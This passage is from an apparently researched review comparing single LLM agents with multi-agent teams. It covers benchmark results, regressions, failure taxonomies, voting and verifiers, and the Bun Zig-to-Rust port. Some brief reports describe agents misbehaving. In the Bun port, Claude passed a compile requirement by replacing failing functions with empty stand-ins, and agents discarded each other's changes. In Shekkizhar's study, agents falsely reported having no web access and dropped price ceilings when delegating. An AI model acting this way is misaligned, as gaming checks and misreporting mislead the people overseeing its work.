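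There is better evidence that checking by other agents removes some errors. Kim and colleagues also found 22.7% fewer factual errors in teams whose agents communicate than in single agents, but 4.6% more in independent teams. The rate at which agents left out information they had already established was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in orchestrated ones. Hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, against 1.8% for orchestrated teams. The orchestrated team's average success was still no higher than the single agent's, so the errors it removed either did not decide the outcome or were replaced by others.

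### Can a formula pick the best arrangement?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. It has 20 parameters, and these are the terms that matter most here:

$$\hat{P} = 0.430 + 0.126\,I + 0.250\,P_1 + 0.040\log(1+n) - 0.236\,P_1\log(1+n) + \dots$$

$I$ is the model's score on a general intelligence index, $P_1$ is the single agent's success rate and $n$ is the number of agents. The equation measures each predictor in standard deviations from its average. The negative term means that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. They stop helping where the two terms that contain $n$ cancel out:

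$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_1 \approx 0.17$$

This is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, or a success rate of about 45%. As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues propose trying a team if a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time.

The rule has some support. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano fixed 1 of 20 bugs alone and 7 with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone and 10 with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues report that the rule agreed with 94% of 16 such cases. But a very low score on 20 tasks is often partly bad luck, so a team could score higher on the same tasks without being better. The rule is also wrong for Workbench, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and teams of peers still did better.

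The threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 could be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would move the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to about 0.7 above it. Configurations on the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 of them contain less information than 260 unrelated results would. After Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the negative term was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$). They still call diminishing returns their most robust finding, mainly because the coefficient of $P_1$ on its own stayed significant. But that coefficient only shows that tasks that are easy for a single agent tend to be easy for teams too. A related term, which combines $P_1$ with the trace-level error factor, also stayed significant and does point towards diminishing returns, but much less directly.

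The paper also concludes that team performance suffers most on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this is even weaker. The conclusion rests on a coefficient of −0.096 for the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so the negative sign suggests that their advantage shrinks as tools are added, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. The peers also did well on Workbench, which has the most tools (16).

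How well does the equation predict? The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (P - \hat{P})^2}{\sum (P - \bar{P})^2}$$

where $P$ is the actual success rate, $\hat{P}$ the prediction and $\bar{P}$ the average. A perfect equation scores 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Kim and colleagues used cross-validation, which means that they fitted the equation to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, five times over. An earlier version of the paper, with four benchmarks, reported a score of 0.513. With six benchmarks the score fell to 0.373, which means that the typical error is still 79% as large as it would be from guessing the average.

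An equation with only the intelligence index, the number of tools and the number of agents scores 0.360. Adding the other 16 parameters, which include all the measurements of how agents coordinate, raises the score by only 0.013. The full equation also has the worst AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, of the four versions in the paper.

Yet the equation picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Both results can be true because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the options in the right order. If the equation predicts 50% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the real figures are 75% and 60%, both predictions are far too low, but the equation still correctly picks the single agent. An error that affects every arrangement on a task equally, such as overestimating the task's difficulty, doesn't change the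 choice.

The held-out configurations also came from familiar benchmarks. When the equation was used to choose an arrangement for GPT-5 on PlanCraft, it had normally already been fitted to results in which other models did badly in teams on PlanCraft. The 87% is therefore a fair estimate for a new model on a task already studied with other models, if the new model resembles them. It is much less informative about a new kind of task.

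The equation had problems with newer models even on a familiar benchmark. Kim and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. All three models have the same intelligence score, so the equation made identical predictions for them. The hybrid team had the highest predicted success rate, at 56%.

| Arrangement | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
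|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent agents | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Central orchestrator | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Peer-to-peer | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The hybrid team was never the best. The predictions for orchestrated teams were off by only about 3% on average, but the choice of arrangement was wrong all three times. The gain from the best team ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 to 14 for the two Gemini models, a difference that a single intelligence score can't capture.

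### When both sides have the same limit on thinking

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly. They limited each system's total reasoning tokens, with limits from 100 to 10,000, and the members of a team had to share that total. The tasks were factual questions from FRAMES and four-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, all of which required several linked facts. The agents had no tools. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, a separate agent worked on each step and a final agent combined the results. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the parallel-roles team, two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic each worked on the whole question.

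The table gives average accuracy over both sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
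| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The single agent has the highest average at every token limit except 100. With plenty of tokens, it keeps its lead over the sequential team, but its lead over debate and parallel roles almost disappears.

Tran and Kiela set aside the exception at 100 tokens because no system can reason usefully with so few. The Gemini comparison also seems uneven, because Google treats the token budget as a guide, not a strict limit. On MuSiQue at the 100-token setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 320 thinking tokens in the sequential team and 84 alone. At that setting, debate led the single agent by only about 2 points with the two open models, which kept to the limit, and by about 14 points with the two Gemini models. So the exception is mostly a result for Gemini, probably in part because the teams used more thinking tokens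 than the setting allowed.

The systems also used far fewer tokens than the larger limits allowed. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 used about 1,300 alone and got 26.3% right. Parallel roles used 4,850 tokens and got 27.1% right, and debate used 4,061 and got 24.0% right. The single agent therefore did about as well with around a quarter to a third as many tokens, which makes the case for it stronger than the matched limits suggest.

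The one clear win for a team at high limits was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, which reached 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, against 41.9% for the plain single agent. But a single agent reached 45.5% when its prompt asked it to start by comparing several readings of the question, so debate may have gained much of its advantage by making Gemini think more. The same prompt did little to help the open models and sometimes made them worse.

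A single agent and a team can have similar average accuracy but get different questions right. Tran and Kiela compared the single agent and the sequential team question by question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Both were right on 265 questions and both were wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. The single agent was just 4.4 points more accurate overall, but switching between them would change whether the answer is correct on one question in six. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent had missed the right entity but hurt when the team drifted away from the question.

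### Separable work and the size of the team

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a task's structure predicts if a single agent or a team will do better. They ran a single agent, three earlier team methods and their own system, SAIGE, in the same harness, using at most four agents and not letting subagents create their own subagents. Terminal Bench 2.1 is a newer version of the command-line test. In NL2Repo, agents build a whole software repository from a written description. In Deep Research Bench II they write research reports, and in AgentIF-OneDay they do everyday jobs with detailed instructions. Each cell gives the score out of 100, with total tokens in millions in brackets.

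| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Earlier team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 (483) | 67.5–71.5 (545–637) | 75.5 (511) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 (827) | 69.1–73.1 (1,007–1,183) | 75.1 (938) |
| NL2Repo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 (1,418) | 41.0–47.4 (1,394–1,577) | 49.2 (1,293) |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 (1,965) | 45.4–52.3 (2,157–2,380) | 53.3 (2,104) |
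| Deep Research Bench II, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 (2,812) | 48.4–54.4 (3,261–3,918) | 55.2 (2,765) |
| Deep Research Bench II, GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 (3,032) | 50.9–54.2 (3,275–3,697) | 55.7 (2,916) |
| AgentIF-OneDay, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 (191) | 52.7–65.9 (221–237) | 71.8 (188) |
| AgentIF-OneDay, GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 (239) | 62.8–67.2 (246–261) | 74.4 (228) |

On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier methods scored below the single agent with both models. On research reports and everyday jobs, two of the three scored above it. Yuan and colleagues then examined the runs and found fewer bridge edges in the programming tasks. SAIGE, which splits a task only at predicted bridges, scored about the same as the single agent on programming.

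The comparison did not hold total tokens equal, although SAIGE's total came out close to the single agent's. On the research reports, SAIGE wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the single agent but read fewer. The extra writing may explain some of its 3-to-4-point lead there. It is less likely to explain an 18-point lead on everyday jobs, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 2 million tokens alone and 3 million with SAIGE.

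On AgentIF-OneDay with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adding agents raised SAIGE's score only up to four. It scored 62.5 with at most two agents, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. The six-agent version read almost twice as many tokens as the four-agent one. Yuan and colleagues note that the tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, which would divide them into three or four parts. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score. The four-agent score is probably a little inflated, because Yuan and colleagues chose that setting for their main results after pilot experiments.

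Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best at seven agents and then fell, while peers using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. On BrowseComp-Plus, seven teams that mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In all three pairs of models that they tested in both roles, the team did better with the stronger model as subagent than as orchestrator, but the difference was 2 to 5 points, which is small on 100 questions.

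### Who designs the split

In most of these experiments, a model or a fixed rule decided how to divide the work. A person who knows the task may divide it much better. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues of six frameworks that build teams automatically. In almost every case, self-consistency beat all six, often for less than a tenth of the cost. This method doesn't divide the work. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is used. According to Anchan and Sen, the audit also found that many of the automated frameworks do much the same thing.

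But on a task with a lot of context, which the automated frameworks also failed, an expert's way of splitting the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. That is the largest gain in any of these comparisons. Poor results from automatically designed teams therefore don't show that splitting work is ineffective in general. The expert had knowledge of the task that the other systems lacked, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much a user would gain just by switching subagents on.

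Splitting a task among agents doesn't guarantee better results, even when the task divides naturally. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and prove that the programs meet their specifications. Such a proof breaks down into many claims, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify each one separately. The researchers compared agents working on these claims in parallel with a single agent that revised its work after each error message. The single agent had 16 separate attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. These are the shares of problems each approach solved on the Verina benchmark.

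| Model | Single agent, 16 attempts | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The team did worse with three of the four models, even though it was allowed up to 1,024 turns (128 agents with 8 turns each), compared with 512 for the 16 attempts. One possible reason is that the claims depend on each other. If an agent finds that its claim can't be proved, the program has to change, which may change what the other agents have to prove. Gloeckle and colleagues did see the team keep improving over hundreds of model calls on difficult sorting programs, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

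On this task, whether the team or the single agent scored higher depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Pro, the team scored only 2.1 points higher, which could easily be chance. With the other models, it scored 7 to 11 points lower, which is less likely to be chance. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same benchmark.

### The comparisons side by side

Effects are in percentage points, or in points out of 100 where the benchmark uses a score.

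| Task | Source | What was matched | Winner | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Kim and colleagues | Model, tools, instructions; stated step limit, but teams took more turns | Team with orchestrator | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | Kim and colleagues | Same | Single agent | 22 to 40 |
| Finding facts on web pages | Kim and colleagues | Same | Peer-to-peer team | 3 |
| Office tasks | Kim and colleagues | Same | Peer-to-peer team | 4 |
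| Fixing bugs, 20 tasks | Kim and colleagues | Same | Single agent, narrowly | 1 to 8 |
| Linked factual questions | Tran and Kiela | Model and limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent or tie, from 500 tokens up | 0 to 4 on average |
| Command-line tasks | Yuan and colleagues | Model and harness, not tokens | Single agent | 1 to 9 |
| Building repositories | Yuan and colleagues | Same | Tie with SAIGE; single agent beats other teams | under 1; 1 to 9 |
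| Research reports | Yuan and colleagues | Same | SAIGE | 3 to 4 |
| Everyday jobs | Yuan and colleagues | Same | SAIGE | 12 to 18 |
| Task with a lot of context | Jwalapuram and colleagues, as described by Anchan and Sen | Model | Split designed by an expert | 40 |
| Programs with proofs | Gloeckle and colleagues | Model; the team had twice as many turns | Single agent with three models, team with one | 7 to 11; 2 |

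## What goes wrong when agents pass work to one another?

The handoff loss measures how much accuracy falls in a handoff, but it doesn't explain why. Engineers who build these systems and researchers who have read the records of runs describe the causes.

### A list of fourteen failures

Most work on the subject uses the 14 kinds of failure that Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Expert annotators read about 150 of these runs, named the problems they saw without using a ready-made list, and merged the names into the 14 kinds. The annotators also labelled some of the same runs separately, discussed their disagreements and tightened the definitions, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, whose kappa with the human annotators was 0.77, labelled a larger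 collection of over 1,600 runs.

| Group | Failure | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
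| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | under 1% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Approving a wrong result after a check | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

One run can have several labels, and even successful runs have some. Since the shares add up to 100%, they are shares of labels, not of runs. Other papers sometimes give different totals for the three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

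Many of these failures have little to do with communication. The three most common are repeating steps, missing the point at which to stop and acting against one's own reasoning. They make up 41% of the labels, and an agent working alone can make all three mistakes. Communication failures (restarting the conversation, not asking, ignoring input and withholding information) together make up only about 12%. The study covers only teams, so it can't show how many of the failures come from working in a team. The high kappa means that people can apply the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that the failures they labelled ruined the runs.

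### Do newer models fail in the same ways?

Cemri and colleagues used models from 2023 to 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies their list of failures to three newer models and compares failed runs with successful ones. The biggest difference was in how often an agent checked a wrong result and approved it. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for gpt-oss-120b. This mistake is therefore a useful warning sign for Gemini but a weaker one for gpt-oss. The paper's overall percentages for each failure match Cemri and colleagues' almost exactly, so they are probably not a new measurement.

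Failure labels from language models also need some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a test in which three models received a team's final answer and the correct one, and disagreed about the detailed cause of the failure. They did not have the full record of the run, which would have made the job easier.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which covers over 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation, such as a buyer or a seller. Subagents in a coding assistant work differently, so the study doesn't directly retest the older list. Software agents also did much of the labelling, and people checked the labels that mattered most. The researchers make claims only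 about which failures occur, not how often.

Even so, their main finding is relevant to ordinary teams. They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against the original source unless the system forced it to, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation.

### An instruction that leaves out a constraint

Anthropic reports that in an early version of its research product, the orchestrator told its subagents to research "the semiconductor shortage". One investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The instruction didn't specify a period or divide up the work. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

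Missing limits can do more harm when agents can spend money or change things. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped or altered price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements when delegating tasks. A subagent that never receives the price ceiling can exceed it without disobeying any instruction.

Sometimes a person leaves out the constraint because it seems too obvious to mention. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had up to 64 agents at a time translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, between two programming languages, from Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts that he asked for all the parts of the new program to compile. Claude did this by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also added long comments explaining workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of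 justification. Both problems stopped within a few hours.

### Two subagents with incompatible assumptions

In June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Cognition, gave an often-repeated example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. An orchestrator has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, so it assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. Even if both understand the game, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work. Giving both the original request doesn't help if it never mentions a style. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that are each acceptable but don't fit together.

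Yan's example is hypothetical, but something similar happened about two minutes into the main translation of Bun. The agents were all working in the same copy of the code. One ran a command that sets unsaved changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then came a command that discards unsaved changes. These commands are normal for a programmer working alone, but here they affected the other agents' files. Sumner banned them and allowed only commands that save one specific file. Giving each agent its own copy would also have prevented the collisions, but the disk didn't have enough space.

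### A doubt that gets lost

Suppose a subagent finds a company's revenue on an undated web page and isn't sure which year it refers to. If its summary contains only the number, the orchestrator will treat it like any other number.

In the port of Bun, an agent left a warning that had no effect. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that spills over into extra blocks of memory. In the original code, each block usually had room for 2,048 names. The agent set the block size to 64 and wrote in a comment that this was temporary until a later phase supplied the correct value. No later phase did. The later workflows took their tasks mostly from lists of compiler errors and failing tests, and the number caused neither. The smaller blocks lowered the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. That was enough for the tests, but Bun crashed on some users' projects that needed more.

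Doubts can also disappear during a discussion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the agent with the correct minority view gave it up. A summary of their final positions would not have shown the disagreement. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to record the agents' first estimates as well as their final ones.

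### A confident wrong report

In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent reported that it couldn't access the web. Its browser tool was off, but it could have downloaded pages with an ordinary command. The researchers describe how a false report like this spreads through a team, with the other agents accepting it and none of them trying again.

In the same study, a legal agent listed an expert report and a spreadsheet as "not provided" in its finished document. Other agents had both files, but the legal agent had never contacted them. A reader couldn't tell from the document whether the files were really missing. Other agents noticed contradictions but didn't act on them. A shopping agent read a merchant's claim that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, saw a warehouse list with units available, and gave up on the purchase anyway.

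A wrong report can also become more convincing as it passes from agent to agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. An orchestrator that asks for the evidence along with the conclusion might catch this, though it has to read more.

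### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

Yan concluded in 2025 that designers should follow two principles. Agents should share the full record of what they have done, not just individual messages. And because every action involves unstated decisions, agents should avoid actions where those decisions may conflict. He recommended ruling out by default any design that broke either principle, which in practice meant using one agent working in one continuous sequence. If its history became too long, another model could compress it. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, as he said Claude Code's did at the time. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan that September, compares handoffs to a game of telephone.

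Anthropic published an account of its research product one day after Yan's post. It reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. Using more tokens might have helped a single agent too. Anthropic also said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. The two companies disagreed less than it seemed, since Yan was mostly worried about agents that write code, and Anthropic's subagents searched for information.

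Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* replies more directly, comparing the dismissal of teams of agents to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The analogy doesn't answer Yan's objection that programming work often can't be done in parallel, because extra cores speed up a program only to the extent that its work can run in parallel.

Yan partly changed his mind within a year. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that some teams of agents now work well, provided that only one agent writes and the others advise or review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes by its coding agent, Devin, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. These figures show that the reviewer finds real problems, but Yan doesn't give a rate of false alarms, so we can't tell how much time they waste.

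The reviewer works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context, which keeps it from adopting the coding agent's assumptions. This seems to contradict Yan's first principle, but the reviewer doesn't add code that has to fit with someone else's. The coding agent still needs the full history to decide which complaints to act on, since the reviewer may object to something the user asked for.

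Cognition has also gone beyond a single writer. One Devin can now split up a large task, start other Devins to work on the parts, and coordinate them. Yan says this took more work than expected. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they hardly knew, and assumed that the agents they had started could see the same information. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that the rest of the team needed unless Cognition specifically worked on it. Yan still considers loosely organised swarms, in which agents negotiate freely with one another, mostly a distraction. His observations are useful, but they come from a company describing its own product, and he doesn't compare a managed team with a single Devin, so they don't measure how well the arrangement works.

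### The Bun port and other large projects

Yan names two well-known demonstrations of many agents working on one program: a 200,000-line web browser from Cursor, which makes a code editor, and a 100,000-line C compiler from Anthropic. He notes that both had a simple test of success, which most software lacks. The port of Bun was larger, and Sumner, who created Bun, describes it in much more detail. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

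The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the translation of all 1,448.

The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that give tasks to agents. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents and its own copy of the code. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning. One of them found that new code, which compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

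None of the translated code worked at first. Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among 64 agents. The workflow ran the compiler only at the start of each round so that the agents wouldn't interfere with one another. Other workflows then fixed failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The tests made almost 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

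Sumner, the only engineer on the port, spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of fixing it by hand. He also compared parts of the old and new code himself and made sure the tests were really running. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

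By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a step that updates Bun's development server was inside a check. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust runs it only while developers are testing and removes the whole check, including the step, from the version that users get. Sumner also lists 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

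Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any official release.

### What can a project without a comparison show?

The port shows that a large team of agents can produce a working program of this size under close supervision, but not that the team wrote better code than a single agent would have. Testing that would require giving one agent the same model, guide, reviewers and tests. Sumner compares the port only with his own estimate of three engineers working for a year.

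There is better evidence that using many agents saved time. Running 64 agents for 11 days gives at most 704 days of agent work, so one agent working alone might have needed up to two years. The real figure is lower because 64 was the peak and half the agents in each group were reviewers, but a single agent almost certainly couldn't have finished in 11 days.

Published projects are also an unrepresentative sample, because a company has little reason to write at length about a team of agents that produced nothing usable, and Anthropic benefits from a success with its own model. The task also suited a team, since the Zig code already specified what each part should do, the guide settled many shared decisions in advance, and the tests could expose an agent's false report of success. A team building a new product from a short description would have none of these, so the port is weak evidence of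 how well such a team would do.

A small comparison would take fairly little work. Someone could translate one of Bun's roughly 100 parts twice, once with a single writer and once with several, using the same guide and reviewers both times. They could then count the bugs that remain in each version.

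## Do repeated attempts, votes and checkers remove errors?

Running a task again can produce a different answer, so people try to catch errors by taking a vote among several attempts. They also use a verifier, which can be a program or another model, to check a result before they accept it. How much either method helps depends largely on correlated failure, the tendency of several attempts (or an attempt and its checker) to go wrong on the same items.

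### What five votes can do

Suppose a single attempt is wrong 10% of the time. If five attempts are independent, a majority vote fails when three, four or all five are wrong, with probability

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9%. This counts all wrong answers as the same answer. If they differ from one another, the right answer can win with fewer than three votes.

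Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because a misleading phrase in the question can mislead all of them. Anchan and Sen represent this by assuming that, with probability $\rho$, all attempts share a single outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. If one attempt fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and a vote among $N$ independent attempts fails with probability $P_N$, the vote now fails with probability

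$$E_N = \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,P_N$$

If each attempt is wrong 10% of the time and five attempts are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time. If all the attempts instead share the same outcome one time in five, and are independent otherwise, the vote is wrong 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.86% = 2.7% of the time. With eleven attempts the error rate is 2.02%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%, because voting can't correct an error that every attempt shares.

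Researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws on a mathematics competition for AI systems, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. But this formula only describes how much the share of correct votes fluctuates. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), the failure rate of a very large vote depends on the share of cases in which a single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

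Two sets of questions with the same average failure rate and the same correlation can therefore give very different results. In each row below, a single attempt fails 10% of the time, and the correlation is 0.2 in every row except the top one.

| How failures are distributed | Five votes fail | Very many votes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same risk on every question | 0.9% | 0% |
| All attempts share one outcome a fifth of the time | 2.7% | 2% |
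| 28% risk on 36% of the questions, none on the rest | 4.9% | 0% |
| 51% risk on 10% of the questions, 5.6% on the rest | 5.2% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a vote among thousands of attempts does no better than a single attempt and worse than a vote among five. On the hard questions, slightly more than half of the attempts give the same wrong answer, so a larger vote is more likely to select it.

### Counting answers or recognising the right one

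A verifier can succeed where a majority vote fails, because only one attempt has to be correct, as long as the verifier recognises it. If five attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, at least three succeed in only 6% of cases, but at least one succeeds in 67%. The single agent in Gloeckle and colleagues' tests benefited from this, because a program checked its proofs and only one of its 16 attempts had to pass.

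When most attempts are right, an unreliable verifier can do worse than a majority vote. If each of five attempts fails 10% of the time, and all five succeed or fail together a fifth of the time and are otherwise independent, at least one is right in 98% of cases. A verifier that picks a right answer in 95% of those cases is wrong 6.9% of the time overall, compared with 2.7% for the vote. It would have to pick a right answer in more than 99.3% of those cases to beat the vote.

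In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which is the score that perfect selection among their answers would achieve. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper overstates the result when it treats the 98.4% as knowledge that the models have collectively, because on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Comparing the vote with the best single model is more useful, although a user would have to know in advance which model that was.

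Voting across different models can still help if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a mixed panel can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model of similar ability, because resampling tends to repeat that model's errors. The Colombian result shows that using different models doesn't guarantee this.

### How much repeated sampling helps now

Self-consistency, a vote among several answers from the same model, once gave large gains. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 17.9-point improvement on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Stronger models have less room to improve this way because they get more problems right at the first attempt.

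Voting across repeated attempts makes current open models more accurate, but by far less than it would if the votes were independent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), eight models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. On the competition problems in MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models already scored about 95% or more, so they had less to gain. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors made in a single attempt in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of these errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

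Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the chance rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Matching wrong answers make voting less effective, because a right answer beats scattered wrong answers more easily than it beats a single popular one. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half its attempts right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

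Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs, which didn't record the model version.

Giving confident answers more weight doesn't seem to fix this. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods across the models and benchmarks, 280 combinations in total, and none reliably beat a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that it also didn't help to tell some voters to start with small cases and others to work backwards, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. The accuracy of the underlying model mattered much more.

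### Several short attempts or one long one

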